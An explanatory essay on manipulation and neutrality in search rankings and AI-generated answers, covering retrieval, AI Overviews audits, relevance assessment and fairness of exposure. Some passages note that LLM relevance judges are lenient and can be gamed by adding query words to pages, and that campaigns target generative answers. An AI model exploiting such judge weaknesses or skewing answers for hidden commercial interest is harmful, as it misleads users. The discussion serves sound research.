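# Manipulation and legitimate influence in search rankings and generated answers

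## How search results and chatbot answers are produced, and who can influence them

A search engine, such as Google or Bing, responds to a query with an ordered list of web pages. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, responds with text composed by a language model. Since 2024, Google has also placed AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, above its list of pages. People use both search engines and chatbots to choose products, look up symptoms and form opinions about candidates, so manufacturers, campaigners and governments care about what appears, and accusations of manipulation are common. AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by June 2026, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. In a Pew Research Center survey of February 2026, 60% of US adults said they read AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were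 not sure.

Five parties can affect a result. The operator is the company that runs the search engine or chatbot and decides how it ranks or answers. A publisher is anyone who puts content on the web that the system may show or use. Advertisers pay for placement, users type the queries, and the state sets the rules for the other four. These roles overlap, as with Google, which is an operator but also publishes through YouTube and sells advertising.

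*Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conflict of interests with a shopper who asks ChatGPT, "What is the best office chair?" The shopper wants neutral advice, and the operator wants to give a helpful answer. An imaginary retailer, ErgoChair, hires a specialist firm to get its own products into the answer.

### From the query to a ranked list

Google has already done much of the work by the time the shopper enters the question in its search engine. It divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving. Programs called crawlers fetch pages, which they find largely by following links. Google's software determines which sites to crawl, how often, and how many pages to fetch from each. A chair maker can help by submitting a list of its pages, or can block the crawler with a file named robots.txt. Crawlers may be unable to reach a review behind a login.

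Google then indexes the pages. Its software analyses each page's text, titles and images, groups pages with similar content, and picks one to represent each group. This affects pages selling chairs, since many shops reprint the manufacturer's description. A publisher can tell Google to leave a page out of the index, and Google may also decide to leave one out itself, for instance because the quality seems low.

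The shopper's query is used only at the serving stage. No search engine can compare a query closely with billions of pages, so a typical one first selects a manageable set of candidates with a quick test, such as shared keywords. It then scores the candidates on more detailed measures of relevance (roughly, how well a page meets the need behind the query) and sorts them by score. Google says it uses hundreds of factors, including the user's location, language and device, so a shopper in Paris and one in Hong Kong may see different chairs. Advertisers can buy labelled places around the organic (unpaid) results, but Google states that it accepts no money for a higher organic rank. Governments can also influence rankings through laws such as the EU's Digital Markets Act, which includes rules on how the largest platforms rank results.

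Publishers who dislike their Google ranking have little recourse. In November 2026, Google gathered its ranking documentation into one hub, with a statement of principles that puts users first and a channel for reporting problems. Publishers can report a drop in their own ranking there, but Schwartz (2026) explains in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* that the channel helps engineers find systemic faults and does not handle appeals from individual sites.

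### From the query to a composed answer

A chatbot draws on its training and on whatever it looks up. In training, developers adjust the model to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the web, and then adjust it further to give the kind of reply they want. Well-known brands carry an advantage from training into later answers. *The Popular Get More Popular*, an audit of brand recommendations, found that the bias towards popular brands was as strong with web search on as with it off. The auditors also checked which brands the GPT model named in its first search query, before it had retrieved any pages. They conclude that their evidence suggests popular brands can reach the answer through the model's memory (*The Popular Get More Popular*, 2026). A new firm like ErgoChair may therefore start at a disadvantage, however good its web pages are.

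The operator gives the model standing instructions before the conversation begins, and the user usually does not see them. According to Google's developer documentation, a company that builds its own chatbot on Gemini can also supply a list of domains to exclude from the search results. A furniture shop could exclude its competitors' sites, and users might not be able to tell from the answer.

Chatbots do not search the web for every question. An earlier Google service for developers scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on how much fresh web data would help, and used a threshold, 0.3 by default, to decide whether to search; in newer Gemini models the choice is part of the model's own processing, according to the trade publication PPC Land. When a search does run, the usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them.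 A typical retriever turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, compares the lists, and passes the *k* documents most similar to the query to the model. Documents ranked lower contribute nothing to the answer. Wen and colleagues point out that a slight change in one page's score can therefore move it into or out of the top *k* and abruptly change the answer for many users at once.

AI Overviews start from Google's ordinary ranking. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the company's documentation of the process. The system checks that the ranked results are relevant and gives snippets from them to the model. The model may also use query fan-out, running further searches on parts of the question. For the chair, these might cover back pain, prices or mesh seats. The model then writes the response and links to pages that support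 it. Google's software separately chooses which links to show the user, balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

The sources cited in an AI Overview differ considerably from the search results listed below it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) issued 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the domains cited in the Overviews were absent from the first page of results. They infer that Google selects these sources with a mechanism distinct from its ranking algorithm. Fan-out may explain at least part of the gap more simply, since extra queries to the same index return pages that the original query did not.

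Publishers can withdraw from generated answers, though the effects are not entirely clear. A site that blocks Google-Extended, a control in robots.txt, keeps its content out of the training of future Gemini models and out of the Gemini chatbot's sources. Google says the control does not affect search ranking or what AI Overviews can use. But when Grossman, Liu and colleagues ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), they found that sites blocking Google-Extended were significantly less likely to appear as sources in AI Overviews. The difference persisted after they accounted for the sites' popularity and subject, but it is a correlation and its cause is unknown. In June 2026 Google began testing a switch, at first with some British website owners, that removes a site from generated answers without affecting its ordinary ranking. Google's announcement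 also mentioned its discussions with the UK's competition regulator, so the state had at least some part in this change to the pool of sources.

The operator also decides whether an Overview appears at all. Xu's team saw one for 64.7% of queries phrased as questions and 9.5% of other queries. The chair query is a question, which makes an Overview more likely, but it is also about shopping, where Overviews have been rarer. Xu's team also found low rates on politically sensitive subjects, and suspects undisclosed editorial discretion. But Grossman's team got an Overview for 93.8% of its questions about what a named politician is known for. Both findings can be true, since Grossman's team used full questions and Xu's team used trending phrases.

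Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 for *The Rise of AI Search*, so changes in users' habits cannot explain their findings. The share of Covid queries with an Overview rose from 1% to 66%. The researchers connect this rise with President Trump's January 2025 order ending federal efforts against misinformation on digital platforms. Two measurements a year apart cannot establish that link, particularly because Google expanded Overviews from 7 countries to 229 over the same period.

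Users can influence what they see, sometimes unintentionally. They can choose Preferred Sources, whose links then stand out in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, according to Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*. When Wen's team reworded 30 queries without changing their meaning, the set of domains cited by the Gemini models changed for every query.

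### What changes when the list becomes an answer

A generated answer can draw on as many sources as a list of results, but it shows the user fewer of them. In Grossman's sample, AI Overviews drew on 9.24 sources on average, compared with 8.75 on the first page of ordinary results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that an Overview on a desktop computer displays up to three sources until the user asks for more, and that one on a phone may display none. Few people look further. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on organic results by 38%, with no gain in reported user satisfaction. A shopper who gets three recommended chairs instead of a longer list cannot tell which chairs the system left out, and asking the chatbot to justify its choice only produces more output from the same process.

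An answer also merges its sources into a single text. Grossman's team found that, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Only one of the several sources it cited said so, a satirical sports account on Facebook. In a list of search results, the joke would have appeared under the account's name. To measure the problem more generally, Xu's team split Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and checked each against the cited pages. They found that 4.1% conflicted with those pages, and a further 7.0% had no support in the text that the team could retrieve.

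The third change is that asking the same question twice is more likely to produce a different top result. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) examined 60,000 responses and found that answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT's recommendations on repeated queries had an average overlap of 0.178, about as low as the overlap between ChatGPT and AI Overviews. Ordinary rankings also vary, but less. Grossman's team compared repeated runs by rank-biased overlap, a measure that runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists and gives most weight to the top places. Ordinary Google results scored 0.86 and the sources of AI Overviews scored 0.69. One screenshot of a chatbot recommending ErgoChair is therefore weak evidence of what other shoppers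 see.

### What a charge of manipulation asserts

Every result described above depends on somebody's choices, so influence alone does not make a result manipulated. Calling a result manipulated implies that it departs from a proper one. The claim therefore requires a baseline (the ranking or answer that should have appeared), a departure from it, and a reason why the departure is improper.

Suppose the firm ErgoChair hired publishes two hundred accurate pages, one for each way a shopper might phrase the question. After the campaign, ChatGPT names ErgoChair first in six runs out of ten, up from three.

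They may still disagree about the baseline. A rival manufacturer will point to the answers given before the campaign, and a consumer group to its own laboratory tests. Google's organic results are another possible baseline and are at least public, but Grossman's team found that they overlapped less with Bing's organic results (a rank-biased overlap of just 0.14) than with the sources of AI Overviews. By that standard, Bing would count as more manipulated than AI Overviews, though hardly anyone would accuse Bing of manipulation for ranking pages differently.

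Even with a baseline, it can be unclear whether the answer has moved away from it. A rise from three runs in ten to six could easily be chance. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that when two items compete closely for first place, even 25 runs identify the leader only 60% of the time. How credibility is measured also matters, and two large audits of Google reached opposite conclusions. Aral's team sorted sources into broad classes of credibility and judged those in AI search less credible than those in ordinary results. Xu's team gave each domain a numerical score and found the sources in AI Overviews more credible. The studies also used different queries and dates, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole disagreement.

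Agreement on both points would not settle what ErgoChair did wrong. Google's guide for website owners forbids creating separate pages for every variation of a query if the purpose is "primarily to manipulate rankings or generative AI responses". The campaign appears to break that rule, although every page is true. Wen and colleagues distinguish benign from malicious optimisation by whether the content is truthful and verifiable. The pages meet that test, but Wen and colleagues separately object to commercial influence that the reader cannot see. ErgoChair might reply that models favour famous brands anyway and that its pages gave shoppers accurate information they would otherwise have missed. That defence reopens the dispute about the baseline, because it assumes the answers were already skewed before the campaign.

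## Why there is no single correct ranking

Researchers in information retrieval, the field of computer science behind search engines, have been testing ways to find and rank documents since the 1950s. Their main criterion is relevance. Their methods identify a best order only after somebody has decided whose need counts and how much more a very good page is worth than a fairly good one. There is therefore no single correct list against which to check a charge of manipulation.

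### Ranking by probability

A search engine can only estimate the probability that a page will help the person who typed the query. Under the probability ranking principle, the best list orders pages from most to least likely to be relevant. Robertson (1977) showed in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* that the principle holds only under certain assumptions.

Ranking pages by their probability of relevance maximizes the average number of relevant pages a reader sees, wherever the reader stops. If a page is directly below one that is less likely to be relevant, swapping the two moves the better candidate up and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. A reader who stops at any point then sees at least as many relevant pages on average as before. Repeating such swaps until no such pair remains puts the whole list in order of probability.

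The argument assumes that a page's value does not depend on the other pages in the list, which Robertson identified as the main weakness. It also assumes that people read from the top down. *Introductory review to quantum information retrieval* (2020) notes that neither assumption generally holds, since one page can make another redundant and people skip results.

Suppose that six in ten people who search for "best office chair" want something cheap and four in ten want relief from back pain. Two pages review cheap chairs and one covers back pain. Each cheap-chair page has a 0.6 probability of being relevant and the back-pain page has 0.4, so sorting by probability puts both cheap-chair pages first. People with back pain must then pass two useless pages, and the average searcher passes 0.8 (0.4 × 2). Moving the back-pain page to second place lowers the average to 0.4, and the bargain hunters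 still find a useful page at the top. *Dynamic Information Retrieval* (2016) works through a similar case with three documents, where a varied list beats the list sorted by probability. But the improvement depends on searchers needing only one useful page. A bargain hunter who wanted to compare two reviews would prefer the original order.

Relevance also comes in degrees. One page may be certain to help a little, while another has an even chance of being perfect or worthless. Sorting by degree of relevance can then give a different order from sorting by probability of relevance. *Ranking in Principle* (Robertson and Belkin, 1978) concluded that neither rule is adequate alone and that no single principle can replace both. It said the only general solution would be to explore the effect of every possible ranking on the user. Ten pages can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, so in practice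 everyone uses approximations.

### Scoring a list with graded judgements

A common approximation is a score called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. A rater gives each result a grade, here from 0 (useless) to 3 (perfect). The grade becomes a gain of 2^grade − 1, so grades of 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1, 3 and 7 points. Each gain is then divided by a discount that grows with the result's position, because people pay less attention to lower results:

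DCG = sum over all positions of (2^grade − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

The discount is 1 in first place, about 1.58 in second and 2 in third. nDCG is the total divided by the highest total possible for any order of the same results, so an ideal order scores 1. Researchers often count only the first ten results and call this measure nDCG@10.

Suppose two shoppers grade three chairs. Ana grades chairs X, Y and Z as 3, 1 and 2, and Ben grades them 1, 3 and 2. Ana's ideal order is X, Z, Y, which scores 7 + 3/1.58 + 1/2, or about 9.39 points, by her grades. By Ben's grades, the same list scores 1 + 3/1.58 + 7/2, or about 6.39. Ben's ideal order would also score 9.39 by his grades, so Ana's ideal list gets 0.68 of the maximum score for Ben.

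| Order | nDCG for Ana | nDCG for Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Z, Y | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| X, Y, Z | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

An operator that wants the highest average score should put Z last, even though both shoppers rate it second best. Either X or Y can go first, since those two orders tie. An operator that wants to protect whichever shopper fares worse should put Z first, because the lower of the two shoppers' scores is then 0.76, the highest it reaches under any order.

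The formula for the gain matters as well. If a grade of 3 were worth 3 points rather than 7, all six orders would have the same average, 0.895. The only reason to put Z last is therefore the decision to count a perfect result as more than twice as valuable as a good one. The grades don't determine whether that decision is right, and it may suit someone who will buy one chair but not someone compiling a shortlist.

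Voting does not reliably solve the problem either. Suppose the operator asks three equally large groups of shoppers to rank the chairs:

- Those who care most about price prefer X, then Y, then Z.
- Those with back pain prefer Y, then Z, then X.
- Those with little space prefer Z, then X, then Y.

Two groups out of three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The majority preferences form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. Whichever chair the operator puts first, two thirds of shoppers would rather see a particular other chair there. Majority voting would produce an order if shoppers differed only in their ideal price and liked chairs less the further their prices were from it. But shoppers who care about different things may not have preferences that fit this pattern.

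### On the topic, or useful to the person

All three chairs are on the topic, but Ana and Ben disagree about which one would be useful to them. The information scientist Brian Vickery separated these two ideas in 1959, calling them subject relevance and user relevance. Later writers divided user relevance further. In one scheme, a page is topically relevant if it can help to answer the question, pertinent if the person can also understand and use it, and useful if it also contains something the person did not know. A biomechanics paper on lumbar support may be on the topic for Ana but too technical for her to understand, and a good buying guide is of little use to her once she has read it.

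Tests of search systems mostly measure the narrower kind. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, explains that these tests treat the user's judgement as the gold standard, but that in the purest laboratory version only the query represents the user. The judge may be the person who asked the question, a specialist standing in for them, an information professional or a bystander such as a student. Researchers use the original questioner least often because that is the hardest to arrange. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the critics' complaint that "topical similarity is not utility" and accepts that laboratory tests are an abstraction, but defends them on the grounds that techniques developed in the laboratory have improved working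 search systems.

The narrower standard has practical advantages. A stranger can judge whether a page is about office chairs without knowing anything about Ana's back. Judging usefulness requires personal information, and the best order then differs from person to person, so outsiders have more trouble auditing it.

Even for the same person, a ranking that is right one month could be wrong the next. In a 1964 experiment that Saracevic reviews, 46 technical professionals marked which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their interests, and repeated the task a month later. Those who judged the full documents agreed with their own earlier choices only 54% of the time. Some may have learnt something or changed projects in the meantime, so the inconsistency was not necessarily due to carelessness.

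### How far assessors disagree

The first recorded test of retrieval systems collapsed because the participants could not agree on which documents were relevant. In the early 1950s, two organisations with rival indexing methods each indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for 98 requests and judged the results. Saracevic recounts that even after each had reviewed the other's choices, their agreement was 30.9%. Later tests avoided this disagreement by using a single judge for each question, which gives a definite answer key based on one person's opinion.

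*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) examined how much this matters, using material from TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, where NIST has research teams run their systems on the same documents and questions. For each of 48 topics, the person who wrote the topic had already judged the documents. Two other assessors then independently judged a sample of up to 200 documents that person had marked relevant and 200 marked irrelevant. According to NIST's summary of the experiment, there were 14 assessors in total.

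Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents that all assessors judged relevant divided by the number that at least one did. Overlap between two assessors ranged from 42% to 49%. Among all three it was 30%, and a second experiment with judges from the University of Waterloo gave 33%, according to Saracevic.

The next step was to score 33 retrieval systems against different combinations of these judgements and see whether the systems changed places. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, is 1 if every pair is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. NIST reports an average of 0.938, which means only about 3 in every 100 pairs of systems swapped.

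The standard reply to critics of relevance testing is that a strict assessor lowers every system's score, but the better system usually still scores higher. Voorhees concludes that the tests are sound for comparing systems, but warns that the absolute scores mean little because they change with the assessor.

The reply is convincing for its purpose, but the stability comes largely from averaging over many questions. Saracevic notes that the order of systems can differ considerably on individual queries and also changes when only highly relevant documents count. The TREC results support the claim that one search engine finds relevant pages more reliably than another, but not the claim that one chair belongs above another, so they give little help to a manufacturer with a complaint about one list.

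Disagreement between assessors may also limit how well any system can do. If a search engine returned the documents one assessor chose, a second assessor would find about 65% of them relevant, and they would include about 65% of the documents the second assessor wanted. Voorhees called this a practical upper bound on performance. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, reply that published results are much better for systems that help reviewers find all the relevant documents in a collection. This may be because those systems can use a reviewer's feedback to learn that person's standard, which a second assessor has to guess.

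Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's study on a newer TREC collection with 43 short queries and four grades of relevance. Eight academics in the field regraded the results, with two assigned to each query. When they only had to separate relevant from irrelevant results, their overlap with the original assessors was 45% to 48%, similar to what Voorhees found. When they used all four grades, it fell to between 11% and 19%. The order of the systems was again stable, with a tau of 0.897.

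Parry's team also asked the assessors to write down what they thought each searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other, who rejected nearly every document, imagined someone with medical knowledge who needed only the link between the speech disorder and the condition. Both are reasonable readings of the query. Another query, "dog day afternoon meaning", could refer to the phrase or the film.

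Parry and colleagues also ranked results by the new assessors' grades and scored those rankings against the original judgements. The assessors scored at most 0.81 on nDCG@10, and leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored much higher might have learnt the original assessors' preferences without being any better at search. Some systems built on large language models ranked lower against other systems under the new judgements.

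### Google's instructions to its raters

Google also relies on human judgement to evaluate its results. According to Shepard's *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard*, it works with more than 10,000 raters, who give a page two ratings. Page Quality measures the page itself, from Lowest to Highest. Needs Met measures how well the page serves the query, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. A hospital's excellent guide to spinal surgery could get the highest Page Quality rating and still get the lowest Needs Met rating when the searcher is shopping for a chair.

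Google's *search quality rater guidelines update* (2023) states that raters' ratings help to evaluate its ranking systems and do not directly influence ranking. A low rating for ErgoChair's website would not push it down. But if a proposed change to the ranking software consistently led to lower ratings, Google would have a reason to reject the change.

The guidelines include a judgment about who deserves to be believed. According to Digital Thrive AI's *google search quality raters instructions gain new page quality guidelines*, the criteria for Page Quality include expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness. Google also counts first-hand experience. These qualities matter most for topics that Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", such as health and finance, where bad information can do serious harm.

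There is a good argument for this, since most people cannot check a medical claim themselves and the standing of the source is some of the best evidence they have. But using that standard is still a choice about whose needs count, and how. A patient deciding whether to have back surgery might get more from another patient's frank account than from a hospital's leaflet. Reputation also takes time to earn, so a standard based on it can favour established organisations over newcomers with equally accurate pages. ErgoChair would face that disadvantage as well as the language models' tendency to favour popular brands.

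In January 2025 Google expanded the advice in its rater guidelines on less common interpretations of a query, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). This applies to queries like "dog day afternoon meaning", where a result can completely satisfy a minority of searchers but not help the rest at all. In September 2025 Google revised its definitions of "Your Money or Your Life" topics and added examples for AI Overviews, as Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports, so raters have guidance for generated answers as well as for lists of results.

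The guidelines publicly describe what Google is aiming for, but they don't give outsiders a way to derive the right order. In May 2026 John Mueller of Google wrote that they are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable responded that they do describe the pages Google wants to rank. Both statements can be true. If one page is better than another on both scales, the guidelines favour it. If one has the better source and the other fits the query better, the order depends on how much weight each scale receives, and Google does not publish the weights in its ranking systems.

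### Language models as judges

Human assessment is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to grade relevance. The model receives a query, a passage and grading instructions, and returns a grade. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual human process with three alternatives that relied on a model to different degrees, using 77 sets of results from 19 teams at TREC 2024. The fully automatic grades put the systems in much the same order as the human grades did, although the human assessors were stricter. The paper concluded that automatic grades could replace human grades for ranking systems.

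*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) notes that agreement in Upadhyay's study was lower for individual topics. The measure matters too. In a test on 812 query-document pairs in Brazilian Portuguese, *NormasTCU* (2026) found that a model's grades could replace human ones for comparing systems by nDCG@10, but not by the share of the top ten results that were relevant. That share depends on a yes-or-no decision about each document, so a lenient judge may distort it more.

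*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this leniency in four small open models. On a four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than human assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. Most of the inflation was modest, with irrelevant passages receiving a low or middling grade rather than the top one. The models were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

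Yu's team also had the models choose the better of two passages, then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. The two answers conflicted in 24% to 45% of pairs. When they were consistent, they matched the human assessors' judgments about 85% to 93% of the time. Length also affected the grades, with summaries tending to receive lower grades than the original passages even though the researchers had checked that the meaning was the same.

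Publishers could exploit some of these faults. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models overrated irrelevant passages because they contained the words of the query. A publisher could add those words to a page on purpose, and an operator that used such a model to judge relevance might count the result as an improvement.

Whoever writes the instructions also chooses a standard. Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, asked six models to judge relevance in five roles, including a subject expert and an evidence checker who marks down unsupported claims even when they are on topic. Changing the role mostly made the models stricter or more lenient and seldom turned a relevant document into an irrelevant one. The order of the search systems stayed similar with the larger models but was less stable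 with the smaller ones, where some systems gained or lost more than others. Somebody still has to decide whether a page that matches the query well but supports its claims poorly should count as relevant.

Evaluation can also be circular, because a model that both ranks the pages and grades the ranking may favor its own choices. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) observes that many researchers have warned of this but few have measured it. One way to limit the risk is to have people grade the cases where the model is least reliable. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes a method meant to find those cases, which uses a few human grades to estimate how far to trust each of the model's grades.

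Most of the models in these studies are small or already old, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes, such as confusing length with relevance. But a better model could not resolve the disagreement between Ana and Ben, because neither of them has made a mistake. A model that always returned the same grades would give an operator a consistent standard because, like a single human assessor, it would apply only one view of what the searcher needs.

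### Plain errors and defensible orders

Some rankings are still worse than others, because people agree much more about what is useless than about what is best. Saracevic describes a 2002 study in which nine students reassessed 5,271 TREC documents. They rejected 25% of the documents that the original assessors had called relevant, but accepted only 1% of those called irrelevant. Parry's team found more disagreement about irrelevant passages. Of 800 passages originally judged irrelevant, 13% received a higher grade, though about three quarters of those received only the lowest grade above irrelevant. In nine cases an assessor called such a passage perfect. Some of these passages referred to their subject only as "it" or "they", and assessors differed on whether a reader would understand. A claim that a page is off topic can therefore be wrong, but it is usually well founded.

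The chair example shows why some ranking errors do not depend on the choice of standard. If the list also contains a page about dining tables, which Ana and Ben both grade 0, any list that puts this page above a chair scores lower for both of them than the same list with the two swapped. This is true regardless of whose need matters more or how much a perfect result is worth. Similarly, an order of good results is wrong if a different order would better serve everyone with a plausible reason for the query.

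False statements are a separate kind of error, because a page can be exactly on topic and still be untrue. A list of results may properly include a false page, for instance when someone is looking for the original source of a hoax. False statements are harder to justify in a generated answer. When an AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner of a fight that had not yet happened, it failed everyone who wanted to know the result, whatever else they wanted. An answer fails in the same way if it gives the wrong price for a chair or attributes to a reviewer something they did not write.

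A reasonable person could defend a range of orders between these errors. A ranking can put price before comfort, or a recognised authority before a page that fits the query more closely. Other aims, such as equal exposure for sellers or a balance of viewpoints, would widen the range, while a legal duty might exclude part of it. Within that range, X appearing above Y is not evidence of manipulation. A complainant needs to know how the order came about, for example whether the operator changed the ranking weights to promote its own product.

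A pattern over many queries can also be evidence, such as an operator's own products coming first in thousands of lists where several orders were defensible. Over that many lists, assessors' individual disagreements should largely average out, as they do when TREC compares systems, unless the assessors share a bias. If they all trust well-known brands, for example, a ranking tilted towards those brands will look accurate however many queries the auditors collect.

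## What neutrality can mean

When several orders are defensible, people who dislike the one they get often complain that it is not neutral. In disputes about rankings and answers, that complaint can have at least five meanings:

1. The operator should apply the same rules to every page.
2. The operator should give no weight to its own interests.
3. Each page should get exposure in proportion to its merit.
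4. Opposing viewpoints should get equal room.
5. Each claim should get weight according to the evidence for it.

### Five meanings, one query

Suppose someone searches for "do kneeling chairs help back pain". Six pages are equally clear, thorough and on the topic. Two answer yes and four answer no. Suppose also that one clinical trial in ten found a benefit. The operator has to put one page first, and could draw it at random in three ways:

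| How the operator draws the top page | "Yes" comes first | Chance for each "yes" page | Chance for each "no" page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all six pages | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| Equal chances for the two views | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Chances that follow the trials | 10% | 5% | 22.5% |

The first method treats all pages alike but gives the two views unequal space. The second gives the views equal space, but a "no" page is half as likely to be shown as an equally good "yes" page. The third follows the evidence and neither treats all pages alike nor balances the views. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) does similar arithmetic with interviews of two Democratic and four Republican candidates, and argues that drawing lots does not make a choice neutral because somebody must first decide what to include in the draw.

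Suppose one of the "yes" pages is the operator's own shopping guide. A rule that favours pages with live prices applies to every page, but it could lift the guide above the other five. If the operator chose the rule for that reason, it is neutral in the first sense but not the second. The operator could avoid suspicion by always listing its guide last, but then it would be applying a separate rule to the guide. Breaking ties alphabetically would apply the same rule to every page and serve no interest of the operator's, but it would permanently rank one page above five others that are just as good.

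Merit and evidence can conflict too, if merit means relevance. In December 2016, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a page from the neo-Nazi group Stormfront denying that it did. Google replied that its algorithms rank pages by relevance and that a high rank is not an endorsement. Phillips-Brown accepts that the page was relevant, since a denial bears on the question as much as an affirmation does. For a search engine that aims only at relevance, the result was correct, however disturbing. Google later demoted the page because its claim was false.

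### Neutral with respect to an aim

Phillips-Brown calls a system neutral only if values outside its aim play no role in its results. If the law tells an agency to distribute vaccines so as to save the most lives, and the agency withholds them from provinces that a rival party governs, it is not acting neutrally. If a search engine aims only at relevance, truth is an outside value, as are the operator's profits and politics. Demoting Stormfront's page therefore counts as bias in such an engine, but not in one that also aims at truth. Anyone who alleges bias has to name the aim, which might be the one the operator states, the one it secretly pursues, or one the law requires.

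By this definition, Phillips-Brown argues, no search engine that aims at relevance can be fully neutral. Suppose one page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes an obscure storm, while another briefly covers Hurricane Katrina, which far more people discuss. The first is more informative, but the second covers a more popular topic. The idea of relevance doesn't determine how much each quality should count, so the operator has to rely on some other value to rank them. The searcher's purpose often settles the question, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to do so.

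The argument assumes that some pages are truly incomparable, which some philosophers deny. But an operator that has to weigh Ana's needs against Ben's faces much the same choice even if all pages are comparable.

According to Phillips-Brown, complaints of bias can have a point even if no search engine is neutral. A value other than relevance can affect a ranking in two ways. It overrides relevance when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one, as when an operator buries an exposé of a politician it supports. Operators can avoid doing that. It complements relevance when it settles a choice that relevance leaves open. Some value has to do this, so a critic can only object to the particular value. For example, an operator might choose its weights because they take little computation. If those weights lean heavily on popularity, they could push down businesses whose owners belong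 to a minority. A complaint about that choice could be a good one even if every ranking involved were defensible.

### Exposure in proportion to merit

A ranking can turn a small difference in merit into a large difference in attention. Suppose 51% of searchers would find one page relevant and 49% would find another relevant. Sorting by probability of relevance always puts the first page on top. If attention falls at the logarithmic rate that nDCG assumes, the second page gets about 37% less exposure than the first, even though it is only 4% less likely to be relevant.

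Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, argue that a ranking system can have responsibilities to the people and products it ranks as well as to its users. Their remedy is to vary the order at random, with carefully chosen probabilities. A page's exposure is then its average over the possible positions:

Exposure = sum over all positions of (probability that the page is there) × (attention that position receives)

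A standard optimisation method finds the probabilities that are most useful to searchers while satisfying a chosen fairness rule. A second procedure turns those probabilities into a mixture of fixed lists, and each searcher gets one of those lists.

To give the two pages above exposure in proportion to their relevance, a search engine must show the 0.51 page first about 54% of the time. The pages then get exposures of 0.83 and 0.80. Multiplying each page's relevance by its exposure and adding the results gives 0.819 for the fixed order and 0.816 for the mixed order, a loss of about 0.4%.

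The loss of usefulness is this small only because the pages are nearly equally relevant. With relevances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving both pages the same exposure would make the ranking about 15% less useful. Strictly proportional exposure would be impossible, because the better page is nine times as relevant and first place brings only 1.6 times the exposure of second. A later rule by the same researchers, described in the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), requires only that the better page get no more than its proportional share, so always putting the 0.9 page first satisfies it.

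Singh and Joachims tested their method on a made-up list of six job applicants. The three men had relevances of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, and the three women had 0.78, 0.77 and 0.76. Sorting by relevance put all the men first, and relative to their relevance they got about 1.75 times as much exposure as the women. Equalising the average exposure of the two groups lowered the list's DCG from 3.8193 to 3.8031, or about 0.4%. But this rule ignores relevance, so if the women's scores had been close to zero, it would have produced the same mixture and lowered DCG much more. Making exposure proportional to each group's relevance lowered DCG less than equalising exposure did.

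The method needs accurate relevance figures, but those figures may already contain the bias that fairness rules are supposed to counter. Singh and Joachims note that the men's small advantage could come from 3% of employers being biased against women, a problem they set aside. Proportional exposure would carry that bias into the ranking. Fairness between groups also doesn't ensure fairness among individuals within each group, so the first man still gets far more attention than the third. Position is also an imperfect guide to attention, and *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that a visually striking result draws more attention than its position predicts.

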